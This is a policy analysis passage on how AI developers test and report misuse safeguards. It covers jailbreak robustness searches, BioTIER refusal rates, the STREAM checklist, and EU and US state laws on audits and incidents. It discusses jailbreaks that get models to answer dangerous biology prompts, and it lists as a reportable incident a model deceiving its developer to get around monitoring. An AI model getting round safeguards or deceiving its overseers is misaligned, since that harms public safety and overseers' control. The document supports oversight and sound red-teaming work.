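The researcher programme is the worst protected, although the average makes it look the best. Its vetting would keep out a well-funded group applying under false pretences, but somebody who steals a researcher's login bypasses the vetting, and the remaining layers are only strong enough to stop a casual user. The public chat's access controls stop nobody, but this matters less because every user still has to get past strong classifiers.

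Using the lowest score of any layer would be too strict, since it would give the public chat a 0 for letting the public in. The route-based formula is still crude, because it gives no credit when two moderate layers together stop more than either does alone. Classifiers could also score a 3 and still miss a topic like the one that most models answered freely in BioTIER. A developer that publishes a level should also publish the scores behind it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring structured ways to estimate remaining risk from safeguard evaluations, accounting for how controls work together. Until those methods mature, a level is more useful for showing where a deployment is weak than for certifying that it is safe.

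### What a checklist can and can't do

An earlier standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), shows what better reporting can achieve without any such score. It is a checklist, developed with 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers, for example, how many questions a test had, who or what graded the answers, how uncertain the scores are, and which results would show that the model does or doesn't have a dangerous capability. It also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

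A checklist like this makes omissions visible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out, which suggests all three companies could have reported more.

McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to grade how well developers report their tests, not the tests themselves, so a developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a poor test. Two developers could also follow the checklist while using different tests. Readers would then understand each score but couldn't compare the two. GovAI's request for shared benchmarks addresses this second problem.

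STREAM has only one item on safeguards, which is to report which ones were active during the test. This is meant to help readers tell a model that couldn't answer from one that refused to. The checklist doesn't cover how many hours testers spent attacking the safeguards, how often the safeguards block harmless questions, or what happens when somebody finds a jailbreak after release.

Many of its items would apply to safeguards with little change. For instance, a developer could state before testing which red-teaming result would make it postpone the release. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a project that could help join the two kinds of report. The group distinguishes tests of an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, and how AI changes what people can do, because each supports different conclusions.

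### Cost, secrecy and cyber misuse

The benchmark recommendation is easy to follow. Running all 542 BioTIER prompts ten times on each of three configurations produces 16,260 answers, which requires very little computing for a frontier developer. SecureBio already offers the benchmark to developers on request.

Robustness testing costs more, partly because a single search is unreliable. If a search is equally likely to succeed in any hour and takes 20 hours on average, the safeguard has a 14% chance of lasting more than 40 hours and passing the hypothetical minimum. Requiring three searches to average more than 40 hours cuts that chance to 6%. Running three 60-hour searches on each of three configurations would take 540 hours and cost $108,000 at $200 an hour. A leading developer can easily afford that for a major release, but there may not be enough skilled testers for every developer to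 repeat it after every update. Developers could run the full search on the most exposed configuration and use benchmarks to check whether the others have changed.

Testing access controls and monitoring is harder, since testers have to try to open accounts under false identities and misuse them undetected. The composite levels depend on these tests, so they are much further from practical use than the seven recommendations.

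A developer with weak safeguards also has little reason to volunteer for a comparison, and Timm and colleagues warn that attackers can compare models and choose that developer's. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all of BioTIER's dangerous prompts. It is an older model, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones in capability.

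Detailed reporting could also help attackers, who could use a breakdown by topic to choose their questions and a breakdown by configuration to choose where to ask them. To avoid revealing which topic most models answered, Marshall and colleagues gave it a code name. Developers could likewise publish the score of their worst category without identifying it. For details too sensitive even in that form, McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* expresses doubt that the danger of informing attackers fully explains why developers say so little about their biological tests.

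Most of the proposal would carry over to cyber misuse. Developers already offer their most capable cyber models in several configurations, with looser safeguards for trusted defenders, so reporting by configuration is at least as important there. McCaslin and colleagues also expect STREAM to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

The benchmark would need more work to cover cybersecurity. BioTIER can include questions that a model should answer for almost nobody, but in cybersecurity the people who repair a flaw often need the same information as those who exploit it. The right answers would also change more often as other models caught up. The time limits would have to be much shorter too, since suspending an account within five days may be soon enough to interrupt a biological attack but is probably too slow for a cyberattack.

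## What the law requires: the European Union, California, New York and Illinois

GovAI's proposal is voluntary, but the European Union and three American states legally require some reporting on safeguards. None of their laws sets a minimum level of robustness for models, and only the EU's directly requires developers to test their models under attack.

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
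|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; some duties, including audits, from 2028 |
| Must developers describe their safeguards? | Yes, to the EU's AI Office | Yes, publicly | Yes, publicly and "in detail" | Yes, publicly |
| Must they test them? | Yes, including under attack | Only as far as their own framework promises | As in California | As in California |
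| Must the result reach a number? | No | No | No | No |
| Who routinely sees the unredacted report? | The AI Office | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | An independent auditor |
| What is the largest penalty? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York |

### The European Union

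The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. It must also reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

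The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Its chairs call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. Signatories must test whether the safeguards work as planned, whether attackers can get around them, and how likely this is to change. The more a release decision depends on the safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be. This sensibly allows a developer to test lightly if its model lacks a dangerous capability, but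 not if it relies on safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable.

The chapter also sets a comparative standard, with no numerical threshold. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Since Anthropic and OpenAI have sold models that withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks, the Commission could argue that a competitor whose model failed against hundreds of them was behind the state of the art. The best-protected competitor could therefore raise the standard, whereas under OpenAI's rival-release clause the worst-protected one can lower it. But because the chapter says only "often", a signatory could dispute whether the requirement applies in a particular case, and no signatory has agreed that FAR.AI's test is the right measure.

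Signatories send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time they release a model or, in some cases, shortly afterwards. The report describes the safeguards and test results, includes random samples of the model's test outputs, and justifies the decision to release. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This requirement is the source of the similar passage in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

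The public sees much less than the regulator. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outside researchers might therefore never see good evidence that a regulator has about safeguards.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and can fine developers that give it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a developer has complied, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law gives the Commission this power explicitly, whereas US officials had to adapt export controls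 in June to get Claude Fable 5 taken offline.

The Commission's power to evaluate models matters most for comparability. It could run the same attacks on several developers' models and grade the answers with the same judge. No state agency can require this under the laws described below. But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and it doesn't have to publish a ranking.

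### The Californian template

California passed the first state law on frontier models in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Governor Gavin Newsom describing the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois then adopted what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "the same core regulatory template".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, and three of them concern safeguards directly:

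- applying safeguards when its assessments show a potential for catastrophe
- reviewing whether the safeguards are adequate before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess how effective the safeguards are

The law requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but it doesn't specify what that approach must be. OpenAI's policy of using outside testers only when it sees fit counts as an approach, as would a promise to have two independent teams attack every model.

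When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't list safeguard tests separately, so their results appear only if the developer's framework made them part of the assessment. For example, a developer that promises 40 hours of expert attacks has to summarise what happened, but one that promises a review of the safeguards by its executives may only have to report that they did it.

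The developer also has to publish a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a model, and its own framework explains how it decides which versions qualify. This requirement could miss changes in safeguards. In the repeated BioTIER test, the share of dangerous prompts that GPT-5.5 refused fell from 67% to 52% within weeks. If a developer loosens a filter outside the model, it can argue that it hasn't modified the model.

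Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, though nobody outside the company routinely reads it.

The rule against false statements is broader than the reporting duties. A developer must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and this covers blog posts and interviews as well as official reports. The rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A fabricated test result would clearly break the rule. "No universal jailbreak found" is harder to classify if an attack had gotten the model to fully answer seven of eight test questions, since the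 statement would be accurate under a definition that requires all eight. The company could defend the statement much more easily if it published that definition.

Employees who manage these risks can take evidence of a violation to the state's Attorney General, and the developer can't use a contract to stop them. This may be the most realistic way for a false claim about safeguards to be exposed, because the people who ran the tests know the results. But the protection covers only employees, so an outside red-teamer or bug-bounty participant who has signed a non-disclosure agreement doesn't get it.

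Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, and the EU could fine it up to $1.5 billion. The state penalty may still be enough to make a company run tests it has promised, since the nine 60-hour searches in the earlier example would cost $108,000, but it is far too small to make the company postpone a profitable release until the safeguards are better.

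### Risks and incidents outside the definition

The three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. One such kind is expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, so the laws cover the safeguards developers have built against such misuse.

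The state laws cover cyber misuse much more narrowly. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to find a flaw in a power company's software and then directed the attack himself, the incident would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it caused. In the tests that led to Fable 5's suspension, Amazon's researchers took several manual steps to turn the model's answers into working scripts. The state laws therefore don't clearly require developers to describe their safeguards against the kind of misuse that worried the federal government most, though most frontier developers include such safeguards in their frameworks anyway.

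The definition is also stricter because it excludes information only if that information is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a competitor's unguarded model, to show that its own model adds nothing. This avoids the weakness that OpenAI's rival-release clause and Anthropic's severity scale share.

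Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These are:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

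The list of reportable incidents doesn't include finding a universal jailbreak or discovering that a safeguard was switched off, as Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were for its contractors. The developer would have to report either one only if it had led to serious harm. Most safeguard failures harm nobody, so incident reports will reveal little about how often safeguards fail.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public-records laws. The states will publish annual summaries, but these will combine incidents from different developers and leave out their names, so readers won't be able to use them to compare companies.

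A law could require developers to report serious safeguard failures confidentially, even when no harm has occurred. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses because accidents are too rare to learn from alone. A serious failure would be difficult to define. Without a severity scale, a state office might receive thousands of reports about trivial jailbreaks, or none because every developer had rated its own failures as minor.

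### New York's power to add requirements

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is nearly the same as California's law, but New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A court might find that a paragraph of general principles satisfies California's wording but not New York's.

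The RAISE Act was originally stricter. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The changes cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. They also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a duty to record tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. That duty would have helped comparability more than anything left in the Act, because someone who can repeat one developer's test can also run it on another's model.

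New York's Act still lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt implementing rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could, for instance, require every large developer to report false-positive rates and the hours red-teamers spent, without setting a pass mark for either. Developers will pay for the office in proportionate shares, which should make it easier for the state to hire people who understand the tests. They will also have to file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in New York, but the items the Act lists for it concern ownership and contacts rather than safeguards.

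### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to independent verification. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the annual audits it requires begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

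Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, the developer hires and pays an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

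The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees all the evidence.

Complying with the law includes complying with one's own framework, so what an audit can find out about safeguards depends on what the framework promises. Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but its policy doesn't specify how to compare them, so an auditor might have to design the comparison. Google DeepMind requires its "appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable. An auditor could confirm that a meeting took place and that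 the participants had the right documents, but would have no standard for judging whether their decision was right.

Audits are likely to be better at finding gaps in coverage than at measuring robustness. An auditor could have found Anthropic's missing classifiers without attempting a jailbreak, by asking for a list of every group with access to a model and the safeguards that applied to each. Auditors are used to checks of this kind, which would catch failures that red-teamers usually miss.

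The timing of the Illinois audit is a weakness. The audit is annual and examines the company's compliance, so a model could be on sale for most of a year, and a successor could replace it, before an auditor looked at how the company had decided to release it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures, and third-party audits of models before deployment were among the three that stood out. The other two were risk assessments before deployment and sharing incident reports and security information.

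Illinois also requires developers to publish the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would let researchers collect every developer's results automatically. But the law doesn't specify common fields, so a program could extract a 98% refusal rate from each of two reports without detecting that one developer had used plain questions and the other jailbreaks.

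### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws about who may audit AI systems. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for designating them. Applicants must show that they are competent and independent, and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Where practicable, it must also align its criteria with existing audit standards to promote "consistency, comparability, and reliability".

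Of the state laws discussed here, only SB 813 names comparability as an aim and sets up a process that could achieve it. If the agency accepted only organisations that reported the attacker's skill, the number of attempts and the judge's error rate, their audits would be much easier to compare. But it could also accept organisations that each use a different method. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its methods, but doesn't have to include results for the models it has assessed.

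The main incentive to take part is that, if someone sues a developer over harm from its model, the court can consider an audit performed to a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer therefore has a reason to apply if it expects a good result, but can stay out if it expects a bad one.

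The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors (official summary in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits of compliance with state AI law. They must avoid interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state.

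An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The summary of the final version has neither rule. Few people can test the safeguards of a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or might want to. Strict rules could have left too few auditors, but without such rules, an auditor may be assessing a likely future employer.

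### Holding developers to their own words

In all three states, developers write their own frameworks and can face penalties for not following them. Before 2026, a company that broke its safety policy risked only criticism. The laws apply to every large developer, including those that would not have published a framework voluntarily.

The best reason for this design is that nobody yet knows which number to put in a statute. In 2025 the obvious choice would probably have been something like xAI's limit of 1 in 20, which a model could have met while still being vulnerable to a universal jailbreak. Newer measures, such as counts of universal jailbreaks and expert hours, still depend heavily on the judges and the testers. A legislature that had chosen one of these measures would have pushed developers to optimise for it. Correcting the mistake might have taken years, whereas a developer can change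 its own framework as soon as a better test appears.

The design also lets developers use different safeguards for different products, and three nearly identical state laws are easier to follow than three unrelated ones.

The objection is that the law punishes precise promises more readily than vague ones. In this invented example, two developers release models of equal capability:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
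|---|---|---|
| Promise in its framework | Experts will fail to find a universal jailbreak in 40 hours | Executives will confirm that the safeguards are adequate |
| Test result | Jailbroken after 35 hours | Jailbroken after ten minutes |
| Position if it releases the model anyway | It broke its framework and faces a penalty | It complied, provided that the executives gave their confirmation |

Developer A has much better safeguards, but only Developer A has clearly broken the law. The law therefore gives it an incentive to replace the 40-hour promise with wording like Developer B's, and its lawyers would probably advise it to do so. It could make the change at any time, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. xAI dropped its numerical limit six months after California's law took effect, and Anthropic replaced several firm commitments with plans two months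 after it took effect. Both companies could have had other reasons, and Anthropic gave its own at length, so the timing doesn't show that the law caused either change.

The rule against misleading statements limits this problem somewhat. If Developer B publicly called its safeguards adequate after the ten-minute jailbreak, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was not reasonable under the circumstances. The state could also argue that a framework with no real content doesn't describe the developer's approach. But the state would need to know about the test result to make either argument. Developer B has no duty to publish that result unless its framework made the test part of its risk assessment, though in Illinois an auditor might find it.

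The design of these laws does little to make developers' reports comparable. The California and New York legislatures both found that developers' reporting was not consistent enough, and declared a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective" information. Their laws standardised the subjects that developers must cover but let developers choose the measurements. METR (2025) has published a template framework, free for anyone to copy, with headings for the effectiveness of safeguards and for independent assessors. If every developer used it, readers would find the relevant passages more quickly, but they still couldn't tell whether a 95% refusal rate at one company was better than seven hours of resistance to attack at another.

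Legislators could have required every developer to disclose the same basic facts about its tests without setting a minimum result. This would have removed much of the advantage of being vague, since Developer B would have had to publish its figure of ten minutes alongside Developer A's 35 hours. New York's office could still require this by regulation, and the Commission could press for it through its requests for information.

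### The White House accord and federal law

The federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. O'Brien (2026) reports that President Trump signed his June order on AI oversight less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one. The review process that followed was confidential, and in a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the president to publish the voluntary framework behind it. Outsiders can't assess whether a government review of safeguards is rigorous unless they can read its rules.

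On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

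The accord's requirement of an external auditor for every signatory goes further, on paper, than California or New York law. But Illinois law specifies what the auditor examines, what the report must contain and when the developer must publish it, and the Attorney General can act if the developer refuses. A company that ignored the accord would face only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. That displeasure could matter, given how quickly the government restricted Fable 5, but it isn't a standard that a developer can plan around or an outsider can check. State law may also apply indirectly. A signatory that falsely claimed an auditor had approved its protections against biological weapons could violate California's rule on misleading statements, which applies regardless of why the company made the claim.

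Congress could replace the state laws. California's law doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it. When the state passed its auditor laws in September, McNerney complained that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, addresses catastrophic risks from AI models but has no legal force.

Each of the three state laws lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the state judges it at least substantially equivalent. The engrossed Illinois text also requires the federal rules to include comparable independent audits. A federal law that displaced the state laws without requiring such audits would remove the only outside check on whether developers keep their promises about safeguards. If federal law required all developers to report the same measurements,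 their reports would be easier to compare than under the three state laws combined.
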